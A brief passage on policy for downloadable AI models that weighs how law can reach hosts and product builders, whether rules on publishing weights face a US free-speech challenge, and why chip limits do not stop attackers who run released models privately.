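Downloadable models are the most serious difficulty, because copies can cross borders without a seller. A law can still reach companies that host such models or, like Airbnb, build products on them. In the United States, rules on publishing weights may face a free-speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

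These measures don't stop an attacker who runs a model privately. Chip limits can delay the training of the next open-weight model, but they don't affect models already released. The main protection against those is to fix the weaknesses attackers could use them to exploit before attackers find them.
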